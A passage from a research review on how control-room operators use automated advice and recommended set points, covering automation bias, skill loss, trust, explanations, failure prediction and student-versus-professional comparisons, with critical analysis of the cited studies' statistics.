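A long run of correct advice did not make people more careless. After five correct diagnoses and no earlier error, six of 22 students followed the wrong one; after 20, three of 22 did. The researchers expected the opposite, but the numbers are too small to show that experience with a reliable aid helps. Twenty correct diagnoses also take only about two hours, and an operator who has seen two thousand may behave differently.

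The early error affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust in the aid. Their trust dropped sharply after the first wrong diagnosis and took about 20 correct ones to recover, but their checking did not slip back. They completed 97.4% of the necessary checks over the whole session, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no error. In this task, the extra checking did not significantly increase the time they took to accept or reject a diagnosis.

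*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic. According to its abstract, neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on a decision aid even when it is wrong, and it affects both experts and beginners. The AutoCAMS results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail still followed the next wrong diagnosis. But a reduction from nine to two would be well worth an hour of simulator training, if it held up in a larger experiment.

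If simulator training includes too many planted errors, operators may start to reject good advice. Manzey and colleagues planted only one error and did not test how people respond to an aid that is wrong in one case out of five.

### When the aid is taken away

A recommendation system can also fail by giving no recommendation, for example because the software crashes or its model doesn't cover an upset. The operator then needs skills they haven't been practicing because the system was doing that work.

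In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, everyone worked without an aid in the first and last blocks. Students who had used the aid for two hours in between diagnosed faults as accurately in the last block as in the first, and faster, so using the aid apparently did not cancel the benefit of practice. This may be because most of them had kept checking the aid's diagnoses, which requires much the same knowledge as diagnosing faults without it.

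Manual control, measured by how long the oxygen level stayed outside its target range during a fault, showed a different pattern. Students who had carried out the actions themselves, with or without a list from the aid, improved considerably between the first and last blocks, while those whose aid had carried out the actions got slightly worse. The difference is just significant (p ≈ 0.04) when the two groups that acted themselves are combined, and Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence as weak. Workload also rose most when the aid disappeared for the group whose aid had carried out the actions.

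Endsley and Kiris (1995) found a similar problem in a planning task, according to the same paper. People took longer to decide after losing their decision aid, especially if the aid had made the decision and they had only approved it. By contrast, Lorenz and colleagues (2002), who used an earlier version of AutoCAMS, found that students with the most automated aid did better after it failed completely. That aid always waited for a fixed time so that students could veto its plan. Students couldn't shorten the wait by confirming early, and they spent more time checking. A mandatory delay might therefore protect skills, but at the methanol tank it would also use up some of the time the advice had saved.

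For set points, these results are only partly reassuring. An operator who enters recommended values still practises switching to manual, entering a number and watching the response, but no longer practises choosing the number. None of these experiments measured that skill separately. In the formaldehyde experiment, people given recommendations had them in all three upsets and never had to manage without them afterwards. Two hours in a laboratory is also a very short time to lose a skill. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months or years in real work, and that their experiment may underestimate them.

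### When the readings are wrong too

The students in AutoCAMS could catch the aid's mistake because the readings were correct. In a cyberattack, the readings themselves may be false.

*Psychophysiological Assessment of Acute Stress in Control Room Operators During Cyberattack Conditions* (Adeboboye, Amazu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of this on the formaldehyde simulator, with engineering students and staff in Turin. Twice in each of three upsets, a simulated attacker will intercept process values between the plant and the display and make them too high or too low. Participants can contact maintenance, field staff, management or an IT team, depending on what they think is wrong. The researchers will record participants' heart rate, blood pressure and breathing, and how quickly they identify the attack. They have not yet published results from participants.

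The plan focuses on stress and does not include the recommendation system. But false readings would be a serious problem for such a system. If an attacker made the nitrogen flow appear to be zero, the influence diagram could diagnose a failed control valve and recommend a higher flow. An operator who then checked the mimic would also see zero flow, as the diagnosis implied, and could send too much nitrogen into a healthy tank. Careful checking works only if the attack leaves at least one reading unaffected, such as a gauge on the tank that a field operator can read.

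The planned experiment would also have difficulty isolating the effect of the attacks, because every upset includes two. Adeboboye and colleagues propose to compare the results with those of the earlier formaldehyde experiment, but that experiment had different participants and a different support display. A second group that faced the same upsets without attacks would make a much better comparison.

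### How many errors remain?

Wrong advice can mislead people often and still leave them better off on average. Suppose that a system is right 90% of the time, and that operators accept all of its good advice and catch 30% of the bad. In 100 upsets, they get the 90 with good advice right and correct three of the ten with bad advice. The overall share of correct actions is

correct = r + (1 − r) × c = 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.93

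where r is the share of advice that is right and c is the share of wrong advice that operators catch and correct.

If the same operators would be right 91% of the time on their own, as the students without an aid were in AutoCAMS, the system reduces their errors from nine to seven by preventing mistakes in ordinary upsets. In the ten upsets with bad advice, however, they get only three right, compared with about nine on their own.

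Whether that is a good trade depends on which upsets these are. Seven errors do as much damage as nine if each is about 30% more damaging. That could easily happen, because a system is most likely to be wrong in situations its designers did not foresee, and these may also be the most dangerous.

All seven remaining errors are values that the system proposed, which makes them harder to find. An operator's unaided mistakes vary, and a colleague may notice an odd value. Here the operator and the system agree in 97 of the 100 upsets, and both are wrong in seven of those. Someone reading the log later would see two matching judgments that appear independent, although one is a copy of the other. Operators who use the same system are also likely to make the same mistake in the same situation.

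Raising the reliability of the advice from 90% to 95% would cut these errors from seven to 3.5. Raising the share of bad advice that operators catch from 30% to 60% would cut them to four. Training operators with deliberate failures might raise that share at a much lower cost than rebuilding the model of the plant.

But the calculation assumes that operators never reject good advice. If operators who were more suspicious rejected 5% of it and did the wrong thing instead, that would add 4.5 errors. If they also caught 30% of the bad advice, they would make 11.5 errors in total, more than the nine they would make with no system.

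## Why do some operators ignore the advice, and do explanations help?

People in the formaldehyde experiment ignored the advice for several reasons, many of which had little to do with distrust. Some didn't notice it or preferred the written procedures. Others gave up on it because they couldn't tell whether their actions were working. Better explanations might have helped, but the experiment can't show this because everyone in the advised group saw the same suggestion box.

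### What people did with the suggestion box

Many people in the advised group preferred the screen-based procedures to the suggestions. Amazu and colleagues, who watched the sessions, also saw some turn to the suggestions only when they realised they had too little time for the full procedure. The researchers do not report how many people did either.

The simulator logs provide a partial check. Amazu and colleagues found that the advised group opened significantly fewer procedures than the comparison group in the tank upset, but they found no significant difference in the other two upsets (p = 0.54 and 0.14). People may have gone back to the procedures as the upsets became harder. The comparison group may also have needed fewer pages the second time because the first signs were familiar.

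Some people missed the advice by accident. Others skipped crucial steps while using the system and failed to solve the problem. The box is so brief that a reader can't safely skip a line. Participants also often forgot to click the acknowledgement button, so the number of clicks is a poor measure of how many suggestions they followed.

Some people dropped the advice because the box seemed to conflict with the written procedure, as could easily happen in the tank upset. An operator halfway through the written troubleshooting might look at the box and see an instruction to switch to manual and enter a single number, although the procedure leads to the same action. When the nitrogen supply fails, the box also changes its diagnosis after ten seconds, while the written procedure stays the same.

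Participants also abandoned actions that may have been correct. Those who were unsure what their actions would do often thought the actions were having no effect and moved on to other procedures, some of them wrong. Some written procedures included a wait of unspecified length. An operator who has entered the right flow may still see a low pressure half a minute later and conclude that the advice was bad.

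In the reactor upset, participants did not fully follow the human supervisor's instructions either. The supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none did so exclusively, because the other alarms kept drawing their attention. Some never called the supervisor. Ignoring a suggestion during an alarm flood is therefore weak evidence of what a person thinks of the system.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that the system not show its suggestions immediately, so that operators rely on their own judgement first and open the suggestions if they want them. This would keep operators in practice at diagnosing faults and avoid some of the confusion. But much of the time saved in the experiment probably came from the early warning, which would be lost if the system hid everything. A designer could show the warning at once, and the steps and the value only when the operator clicks. The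 experiment did not test either arrangement.

### Where six people looked

The eye-tracking glasses showed that people in the advised group worked in four ways. Some looked only at the suggested steps, some only at the steps and the recommended value, and some only at the written procedures. Others checked the suggested steps against the procedures. The three pairs of people that Abbas and colleagues compared, mentioned earlier, illustrate these patterns. The numbers in brackets are each person's own rating of their familiarity with the process industry, from 1 to 5.

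| Pair | First person | Second person | Who recovered faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggested steps only (1) | Steps and value (3) | First |
| 2 | Written procedures (4) | Steps and value (3) | Second |
| 3 | Steps and procedures (3) | Steps and value (3) | Second |

In each pair, the person who recovered faster also had milder consequences at the plant. The person who used the value did better in two of the three pairs, but there would be a 50% chance of that happening in at least two pairs even if the value made no difference.

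The comparison is also somewhat circular. The researchers sorted people partly by where they looked and partly by how closely their settings matched the recommended values, so those classified as users of the value were bound to follow it fairly closely. A heat map also shows only where someone looked, and a person may read the number carefully and still reject it.

Abbas and colleagues observe that people with more industry experience tended to prefer the written procedures, while those with the least preferred the suggestions. This pattern comes from only two of the six people, one with a rating of 4 and one with a rating of 1, since the others all gave a 3. But people who were more familiar with control rooms used the suggestions more and rated them as more helpful. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether experience makes people more or less willing to take advice.

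In the second pair, the person who used the written procedures failed, yet reported more trust in the system than the partner who followed its advice. The researchers suggest that this person thought, in hindsight, that following the advice would have gone better. Whatever the reason, a trust rating does not reliably show whether someone followed the advice.

### Does trust make people faster?

After all three upsets, the advised group answered questions about the system, including how much they trusted it, how easy it was to understand and how much extra work it caused. People who trusted it more had reacted faster and had a lower pulse and skin conductance. People whose settings stayed closer to the recommended values had also reacted and recovered faster, and rated the system more helpful.

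People rated their trust at the end, so reacting quickly may have led them to trust the system, rather than the other way round. Someone who had reacted quickly and watched the pressure recover had a good reason to trust it by then. A capable person might also both react quickly and see sooner that the advice was sensible. The link between trust and speed therefore doesn't show that a plant could speed up its operators by winning their trust.

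The link between closeness and speed may be partly built into the measure, which averages the gap between a person's setting and the recommended value over time. If the average includes the time before a person acts, slow people get a larger gap even when they follow the advice exactly. For example, suppose that no nitrogen flows until the operator acts, and that the system recommends 5.6 cubic metres an hour throughout a ten-minute period. An operator who enters 5.6 after one minute has an average gap of

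5.6 × 1 / 10 = 0.56

and one who enters 5.6 after four minutes has an average gap of

5.6 × 4 / 10 = 2.24.

The second operator appears to have followed the advice four times less closely, although both entered the same number.

The statistics are also weaker than they look. Abbas and colleagues report that reaction time was still significantly linked to trust and to closeness to the recommended values after they corrected for multiple tests. But they describe the test as a two-sample t-test, which compares averages and can't show whether two measures rise and fall together. Their threshold of 0.0019 corrects for about 26 tests, but 26 measures can form 325 pairs. In a group of 25 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to pass the threshold for 26 tests and about 0.7 to pass the one for 325. The published chart includes every correlation above 0.4 that passed their test.

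People who found the system an additional burden reacted faster and had fewer alarms, which puzzled the researchers. A simple explanation is that they were the ones who used it. Reading the suggestions, acknowledging them and adjusting a value is work, and people who ignore the suggestions don't have to do it. If this explanation is right, complaints about workload may come from the operators who benefit most.

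### Confidence in one's own skill

Research on trust in process control began long before this kind of advice. Much of it used a simulated pasteurisation plant that people could control manually or leave to automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported four experiments that tracked people's trust in the automatic controllers, their confidence in controlling the plant manually, and whether they chose automatic or manual control.

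*Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin, 2016) cites Lee and Moray's (1994) finding that people often forgo automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in the automation. For example, if two operators both rate their trust in a controller at 6 out of 10, the one who rates their own skill at 8 would tend to take over, while the one who rates it at 4 would tend to leave the controller on.

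This gives a different explanation of why someone might ignore a recommended set point, because an operator can think the system is good and still prefer to work out the value themselves. The person in the second pair fits this description, having had the most industry experience of the six and used the written procedures while reporting relatively high trust. But this is only one person, who gave the trust rating after failing. The formaldehyde data can't test the idea properly because the questions about the advice covered trust and helpfulness but not how confident people were of managing without it.

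If operators who are more confident in their own skill are less likely to follow advice, training them to manage upsets alone could make them use the system less. That improves the outcome when their confidence is justified, as when an expert overrules mediocre advice, but makes it worse when an overconfident beginner overrules good advice.

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two further experiments on a simulated process. People based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even when it did not affect overall system performance. Apart from a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience.

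The finding about harmless errors is relevant to the formaldehyde system. The brief misdiagnosis of the nitrogen supply failure hardly affected the tank, but an operator who saw the message change may have trusted the next one less. At the reactor, the first recommended action had no effect. A designer could reduce this loss of trust by labelling the first message as provisional, for example "control valve or nitrogen supply failure, checking", which would also be more accurate.

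Researchers disagree about how trust develops. Muir and Moray expected people to judge first whether a machine behaves predictably, then whether they can depend on it, and only later to have faith that it will cope with new situations. Their results suggested the opposite order, according to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, which set out to retest the question with a reprogrammed version of the plant. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. For a plant that introduces a recommendation system, this suggests that operators would gain more trust from seeing the system perform well than from a persuasive presentation.

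Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, count the pasteurisation studies among the evidence that trust affects reliance on automation. The comparison with recommended set points is limited, because switching on an automatic controller obviously saves the operator work, whereas an operator who accepts a recommended value still has to enter it and watch the result. Since a recommendation saves less work, even an operator who trusts the system may see little reason to consult it.

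### What could an explanation add?

The suggestion box partly explains the advice by naming the fault and warning of possible consequences. It doesn't show why the system flagged that fault or why it recommends 5.6 instead of 4.5, and these two gaps need different solutions.

The diagnosis is easier to explain than the exact value. The display could show that the controller is in automatic mode, that hardly any nitrogen is flowing, and that a failed control valve would account for both. An operator could check this against the mimic in a few seconds. The learning agent that proposes the value has no such chain of reasons to display. But the system could use its ten-minute forecast to show how the pressure should develop with a flow of 5.6 and with a flow of 4.5. That would justify the number by its expected effect, without explaining how the agent arrived at it.

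A forecast would also address one reason people gave up. If the display showed that the pressure should start to rise within two minutes, an operator would know how long to wait and would have reason to suspect a problem if it was still falling after five. Amazu and colleagues similarly recommend real-time feedback because participants who followed the suggestions were often unsure whether their actions were working.

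Operators who supervise a model predictive controller in closed-loop control must similarly understand what the controller is doing before they can decide whether to intervene. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analysed the mental work this involves, found that the existing displays relied on tables of numbers, and then designed a decision support system for these operators. A design case study like this can identify what operators need to see, but finding out whether the new display improves their decisions requires comparing it with the old one.

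The formaldehyde experiment provides only indirect evidence on explanations. The people who found the advice easier to understand and scored higher on SPAM saw the same box as everyone else in their group, so the difference lay in the people. Someone who already understands why a tank loses pressure will find a short message clear and answer questions about the tank well. Participants who said that the exact value increased their trust had reacted faster, but this could also reflect differences between people. A precise number also isn't an explanation, and may just look more authoritative than a range.

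To test what explanations do, researchers would have to give them to only some people and measure liking, trust, speed and error detection separately, because an explanation can raise one and lower another. Suppose that, without an explanation, people accept 70% of good advice and 40% of bad advice. If an explanation raises these figures to 85% and 55%, people trust the system more and act on more good advice, but they distinguish good advice from bad no better than before. If the figures change to 85% and 25%, the explanation has helped them tell good advice from bad. A questionnaire about trust could give the same result in both cases.

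Wrong advice can come with a convincing explanation, and the operator may then stop checking it. In the AutoCAMS experiments described earlier, some students opened every necessary reading and still missed that the readings contradicted the diagnosis. It may therefore help to display the reading that the diagnosis implies next to the actual one, such as "expected nitrogen flow: near zero; measured: 3.9". The operator could then see the mismatch without remembering what to look for. This is only a suggestion, since those experiments did not vary the explanation, and it would not help if the sensor were wrong.

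Any explanation also takes time to read. An operator with one alarm and several minutes to act has time for an extra sentence. In an alarm flood, operators would have to read it along with everything else on the screen, when they already struggled to follow the recommended values.

### Offering help only to people who are about to fail

Another approach is to leave operators alone until they seem likely to fail. Abbas and colleagues' proposed addition, which would predict failure from the logs, could work this way. Besides asking for permission to take over, it could advise the operator or alert a supervisor. The researchers point out that alerting a supervisor raises ethical questions, because it discloses information about the operator's state. They have not yet tested this kind of help with people.

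The proposal relies on the 95.8% prediction accuracy mentioned earlier, which applies only to the reactor upset. The hidden Markov model assigned each second of the session to one of three unnamed states, and the researchers then compared these states with the outcomes. "State 2" appeared for people who failed and not for those who succeeded, so the researchers interpreted it as a sign of coming failure.

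The pattern is promising, but Abbas and colleagues do not describe testing the model on people whose data it had not already used. They also used software to search for the model's best settings, and they decided which of the three states meant failure after seeing who had failed. Both steps can make a model fit the people studied better than it would fit new people. Their earlier preprint reports the same figure, also without a separate test.

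It is also unclear what the 95.8% measures. It matches 46 correct predictions for 48 people, but it could also be a share of seconds. The model's input includes the process values, and an overheated reactor was one of the criteria for failure, so the model may partly have detected a reactor that was already heating up. Sample plots show "state 2" well before the failure, but without an average lead time it is hard to say whether the model would give more warning than an ordinary temperature alarm.

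Amazu and colleagues fitted two statistical models to data from all three upsets. They tested the better one, a Bayesian network, 1,000 times, each time setting aside a different random part of the data for the test and fitting the model to the rest. On average, the model was right in 89.5% of cases and identified 77.8% of the failures.

Even this result needs a baseline. About 59 of the 82 cases in each test were successes, so a program that always predicted success would be right 72% of the time. A slightly better rule is to predict failure for every reactor upset and success for the other two. According to the network's own estimates, averaged over the four groups, people failed in about 1% of the tank upsets, 17% of the supply failures and 65% of the reactor upsets. The simple rule would therefore be right in

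(99% + 83% + 65%) / 3 ≈ 82%

of cases. It would also catch about 78% of the failures, the same share as the network. What the network adds is fewer false alarms. When it predicted failure, it was right 84% of the time, compared with about 65% for the simple rule.

The network also used information that would not be available during an upset, because its best predictor was the number of alarms over the whole session. A control-room system would have to make its prediction after a few minutes, using only the alarms so far, and would probably be less accurate. In a regression that also included questionnaire scores, SART and NASA-TLX helped to predict failure. But people fill in those questionnaires after the upset, when they usually know how it went, so the scores can't trigger help in time.

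False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real plant if operators there rarely fail. In the tests, the network wrongly predicted failure for about 6% of the people who succeeded. If operators would fail in ten of 1,000 upsets, a system with the same error rates would offer help in about eight of those ten and in 58 of the other 990. Roughly seven out of eight offers would be unnecessary, and operators might learn to dismiss them as they do nuisance alarms.

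Timing is also a problem, because an operator who is about to fail is probably dealing with many alarms. Advice that arrives only then would have to be very simple. A request to let the system take over might work better, but the operator would have to judge it under the same pressure.

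## Do trained operators respond as students do?

On the same simulator, trained operators make fewer errors than students and are much better at working out what is wrong with the plant. It is less clear whether they respond differently to advice, because most experiments with professionals tested other kinds of automation.

The formaldehyde experiment can't show whether trained operators respond as students do, because most of its participants were students. Amazu and colleagues describe the participants as junior process engineers, and some were staff who knew the process. But their mean age was 25, so few can have had long careers.

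A direct test would give students and professional operators the same recommendation system and the same process upsets. The closest comparisons had both groups use the same simulator, but without a recommendation system. Other studies tested only professionals, on different tasks, so any conclusion about whether the two groups respond differently to recommendations depends on comparing studies that were not designed for it.

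### Students and operators on one simulator

*Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 professional reactor operators with 20 nuclear engineering students in South Korea. Each worked alone, with paper procedures, on Rancor, a simplified simulator of a nuclear power plant. Each handled three routine scenarios, such as starting up the reactor, and three upsets, such as a failed pump.

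Students made about nine errors per 1,000 tasks and operators about six (p = 0.046). Students also found the work harder (p = 0.001) and rated their situation awareness lower (p = 0.03). The evidence is somewhat weaker than these p-values suggest, because the analysis appears to treat the 240 runs from only 40 people as independent.

The published averages imply that operators took longer per task than students in routine scenarios (6.2 seconds against 5.6) but less time in upsets (3.4 against 4.7). Park and colleagues say in their discussion that operators were slower in upsets, which doesn't fit their figures. If operators at other plants are also faster than students in upsets, experiments with students overstate how much time advice could save operators.

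The relationship between workload ratings and errors also differed between the two groups. Students made more errors in the runs they rated as harder (a correlation of 0.49), but for operators the correlation was weak and not significant (0.17). Operators made fewer errors, which makes a link harder to find. Still, a system that lowers both workload and errors for students might lower only workload for operators.

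*Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) adds results from a second, more complex simulator. Its data cover 36 licensed operators and 36 students in total. "Setting a value" in the table means moving a control to a stated position, such as opening a valve to 50%, a task similar to entering a recommended set point.

| Simulator and task | Errors by students | Errors by operators |
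|---|---|---|
| Rancor, all tasks | 78 in 8,307 (0.9%) | 54 in 8,368 (0.6%) |
| Complex simulator, all tasks | 86 in 9,048 (1.0%) | 28 in 9,360 (0.3%) |
| Rancor, setting a value | 23 in 556 (4.1%) | 17 in 565 (3.0%) |
| Complex simulator, setting a value | 3 in 259 (1.2%) | 0 in 274 |
| Complex simulator, interpreting the situation | 10 in 50 (20%) | 0 in 47 |

Students made about one and a half times as many errors as operators on Rancor, and about three times as many on the complex simulator. Both groups were new to Rancor, so the operators could use their general knowledge of reactors but not their familiarity with a particular plant. The gap could be even larger in an operator's own control room.

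The most striking difference is in the last row, which covers tasks such as diagnosing the fault. Operators made no errors on these tasks and students made ten, though a few students may have made most of them. The recommendation system in the formaldehyde experiment supplies this kind of diagnosis, so students probably had more to gain from it than operators would.

That may apply only to familiar faults. The two accidents on the complex simulator were a ruptured steam generator tube and a complete loss of feedwater, and crews at Korean plants practise both in their regular training. A fault that nobody had practised might have confused the operators too.

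The Rancor data also allow a comparison of automatic and manual control. With automatic control, participants chose a target on a slider and pressed "Go", much as an operator enters a set point. With manual control, they moved the reactor's control rods themselves. Students were about four times as likely to make an error on the automated tasks as on the manual ones, and operators were about 1.7 times as likely. The operators' result was not statistically significant, and Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may cancel the increase in errors.

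The evidence that expertise helps is weak. The students' result is significant only at the lenient threshold of p < 0.1, and the operators' result points in the same direction. Showing that expertise helps would require testing the difference between the groups. The researchers' explanation for the errors is more useful. Participants had to keep the core temperature below 399 °C while the reactor started up, and many students stopped watching the temperature once the automatic control was running. Someone who has just entered a recommended nitrogen flow could neglect the tank pressure in the same way.

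*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 students with 18 operators on the same touchscreen simulator. The two groups' overall workload ratings on the NASA-TLX did not differ significantly, and about 60% of each group gave ratings that the researchers classify as low.

But the researchers had simplified the work so that it would be about as demanding for novices as real work is for experts. The procedure had only 12 steps, and in each one participants checked an instrument, watched for a change or operated a control. No step required a diagnosis, the task on which the gap had been largest in the other simulator. With 18 operators, the study was likely to detect only fairly large differences, of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more.

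Lin and colleagues also report results from 30 other operators, who followed a much longer emergency procedure on an older type of control panel. Twelve of them rated their workload as high, compared with one of the 18 who used the touchscreen. The task and the equipment can evidently matter as much as experience.

### Do professionals lose track when software does more?

Laboratory studies suggest that automation involves a trade-off. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 studies that varied how much of a task the software took over. More automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but people were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

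The meta-analysis included few real operators in realistic settings, as three of the researchers behind it later acknowledged. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the effect with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a complete control room. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three levels of support from a computerised procedure system.

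Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload did not fall as predicted, and crews did not handle failures significantly worse. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that designers should be cautious about applying laboratory results to complex work. In an earlier paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question more broadly why design guidance still depends on a model of doubtful predictive value.

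Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) that the experiment was not a fair test. A valve in the plant stuck while the procedure system kept working, and a system that helps crews with faults should help them with that kind of fault. A test of the lumberjack effect would require the system itself to suggest a wrong step or stop working.

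They also object to the measure of awareness, in which operators said how important different plant measurements were. An operator at the methanol tank might know that the nitrogen flow is the most important reading without noticing that it has dropped to zero. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. And with eight crews in each condition, it could easily have missed a real effect.

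Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had already defended the awareness measure in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides that seems to cover the same experiment. They pointed out that the measure responded to differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. These results show that it detects something real, but not that it measures whether operators know the current readings.

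The slides also show that the rise in awareness was of borderline significance (p of about 0.05). The crews' own ratings of how well they stayed "in the loop" differed more clearly between the levels of support, and they favoured the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues argue that these ratings deserved more weight because the questions were about the exact problem under study. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that professionals are immune to this effect.

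The most important objection for recommended set points is that the software never failed. The experiment shows how licensed crews manage a plant fault while their support system is working, and the formaldehyde experiment mostly tested the same situation. People in the formaldehyde experiment scored lower on spoken questions about the plant when they had recommendations, while the licensed crews' awareness scores were, if anything, higher with more support. Experience could explain this difference, but so could the very different measures of awareness.

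Two other experiments in the slides have similar limits. In one, on a simulator of the French electricity company EDF, people worked faster with automated procedures in routine conditions. Their awareness, workload and handling of failures did not change significantly. The published statistics suggest that only about six people took part. One slide describes them as mostly engineers, but a later slide describes them as licensed operators.

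In the other, from 2009, automation took a whole simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for moments when a crew had lost track and found 17 probable cases, which plant experts then examined. The researchers conclude that performance did not decline as expected. But every crew worked with the same high level of automation, so the study can't show whether the crews would have done better with less automation.

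All of this work predates language models. *NuHF Claw* (2026) describes a framework for nuclear control rooms in which AI agents support operators with procedures and estimate, as the work goes on, how likely an operator is to make an error. A separate layer checks the recommendations against safety limits, and the operator makes the final decision. Long simulator trials with active crews are planned as future work, so the paper shows what developers are building but does not yet provide evidence of how operators respond to it.

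### One expert and a system for the power grid

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested something closer to recommended set points. The system, ACAT, used a neural network to propose steps such as changing a generator's output. The study had only one participant, an expert user who worked in a replica of a power-grid control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

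Over three days, the participant worked on seven problems, each both with and without recommendations. In every problem, the loss of a line or transformer could push other equipment beyond its limits. He took longer with recommendations in four of the seven. In three of those four, he had the recommendations on his first attempt, so practice could explain why he was faster without them.

The fourth operator solved the problem in 468 seconds without recommendations. He then took 918 seconds to solve it again with them, so familiarity with the problem can't explain the difference. (The paper gives no unit, but seconds fit the rest of the description.) He spent some of the extra time checking the system's proposal, but his second solution was better because it required much smaller changes to the grid, with a penalty score of 182 instead of 369.

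On a scale from 1 to 5, the operator's average trust in the system was between 1.7 and 2.3 in five of the seven problems, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. One reason was that the system identified locations by number, whereas operators know them by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. Another was that it proposed cutting off customers too often. Operators treat this as a last resort, and he solved every problem without it. His workload ratings hardly differed between the two conditions.

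Wenskovitch and colleagues use these results to show developers what to fix, which is a reasonable use of a pilot study. ACAT was an early prototype, at level 3 on a nine-level scale of technical maturity, so the results are weak evidence of how a mature system would affect operators in general. But they show that an expert may reject advice because it conflicts with good practice. A student who didn't know that cutting off customers is a last resort might have accepted such advice.

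The grid task also differs from the tank upset. Grid operators are often trying to prevent a problem, whereas the pressure in the methanol tank is already falling. The manual allowed grid operators 15 or 30 minutes for urgent cases, and they could test a solution on a study console before applying it to the simulated grid. The tank operator can't test a solution first. A process plant with a good simulator could make this possible, but only for upsets that develop slowly enough.

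The rehearsal did not prevent every error. In one problem with recommendations, the participant found a complete solution on the study console but left out a step when he applied it, because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough. Some equipment remained outside its limits.

### How experience could change the effect of advice

Operators might catch more wrong advice than students because they know what a plausible value looks like. In the Korean simulator studies, operators noticed and corrected only 19% of their own errors (15 of 79), but students corrected even fewer, 4% (6 of 150). This evidence is indirect, because noticing one's own error is different from doubting a system's recommendation.

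Expertise does not fully protect people from the effects of wrong advice. The professional pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, described earlier, performed worse when the advice was wrong than when they had none.

Correct advice might also help professionals less, since they already diagnose common faults well. But they can still gain a lot from better support. In Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006), the consultant Jamie Errington describes a test in which 21 professional operators at a North American ethylene plant handled simulated versions of past incidents. Ten operators used traditional displays, and 11 used displays that showed several levels of detail and recent trends side by side.

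| Result | Traditional displays | New displays |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the problem before the first alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Average time to deal with the upset | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Dealt with the upset successfully | 70% | 96% |

The operators with traditional displays failed in 30% of the upsets, despite several years of experience with those displays. An early warning might therefore help professionals as well as students. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though, because the two groups came from different units and each used its own unit's displays, so differences between the units or their staff could account for part of the gap. The new displays also came from a consortium led by Honeywell, which sells control systems. Neither group received recommendations, so the test shows how much operators could improve but not whether recommendations would help them do so.

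Firm habits could help or hurt performance. An operator who always checks the nitrogen flow before changing a set point will be harder to mislead, but one who always starts with the written procedure may lose minutes the system could have saved. The evidence on habits is slight. The grid participant trusted his procedures more than the system. Of the six participants Abbas and colleagues compared in the formaldehyde experiment, the one with the most industry experience relied on the procedures and failed.

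Real operators also work in teams, whereas the formaldehyde participants worked alone but could call a supervisor. Park and colleagues compare operators working alone on the complex simulator with crews training on full-scope simulators of digital control rooms. Crews corrected 15 of 27 errors in gathering information, such as misreading an indicator, while lone operators corrected 1 of 12. Crews corrected 10 of 77 errors in carrying out an action, and lone operators corrected 1 of 9, a similar rate.

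The simulators and tasks differed, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that a colleague is quite likely to catch a misread nitrogen flow but much less likely to correct a wrong value once someone has entered it. A bad recommendation shown to the whole crew could also mislead everyone at once. The Korean data don't show whether this happens, because the errors there came from people, not from an adviser.

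Accountability is the most speculative of these factors. An operator whose mistake could injure people or end their own career may check advice more carefully than a student. The operator might also follow the system because that is easier to defend afterwards. None of the experiments described here varied accountability, and even the licensed crews worked in simulators, where a mistake could not damage a real plant.

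### What can eight crews show?

Licensed operators are hard to recruit, so experiments with them are usually small. Smaller experiments have less statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. This makes results such as "no significant difference" difficult to interpret.

Suppose that eight crews each handle one upset with wrong advice and a similar one with no advice. On average, wrong advice really does delay crews by 60 seconds, but the delay varies from crew to crew with a standard deviation of 120 seconds. To be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, an average delay with this standard deviation has to exceed

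2.36 × 120 / √8 ≈ 100 seconds.

The factor 2.36 comes from the t-test for eight pairs of measurements. By chance, the standard deviation among eight crews will often be higher or lower than 120 seconds, which raises or lowers the 100-second threshold for significance. Allowing for this, about 23% of such experiments (the power) would find a significant delay if the true delay were one minute. Raising the power to 80% would take 34 crews, or a true delay of about 140 seconds with eight crews.

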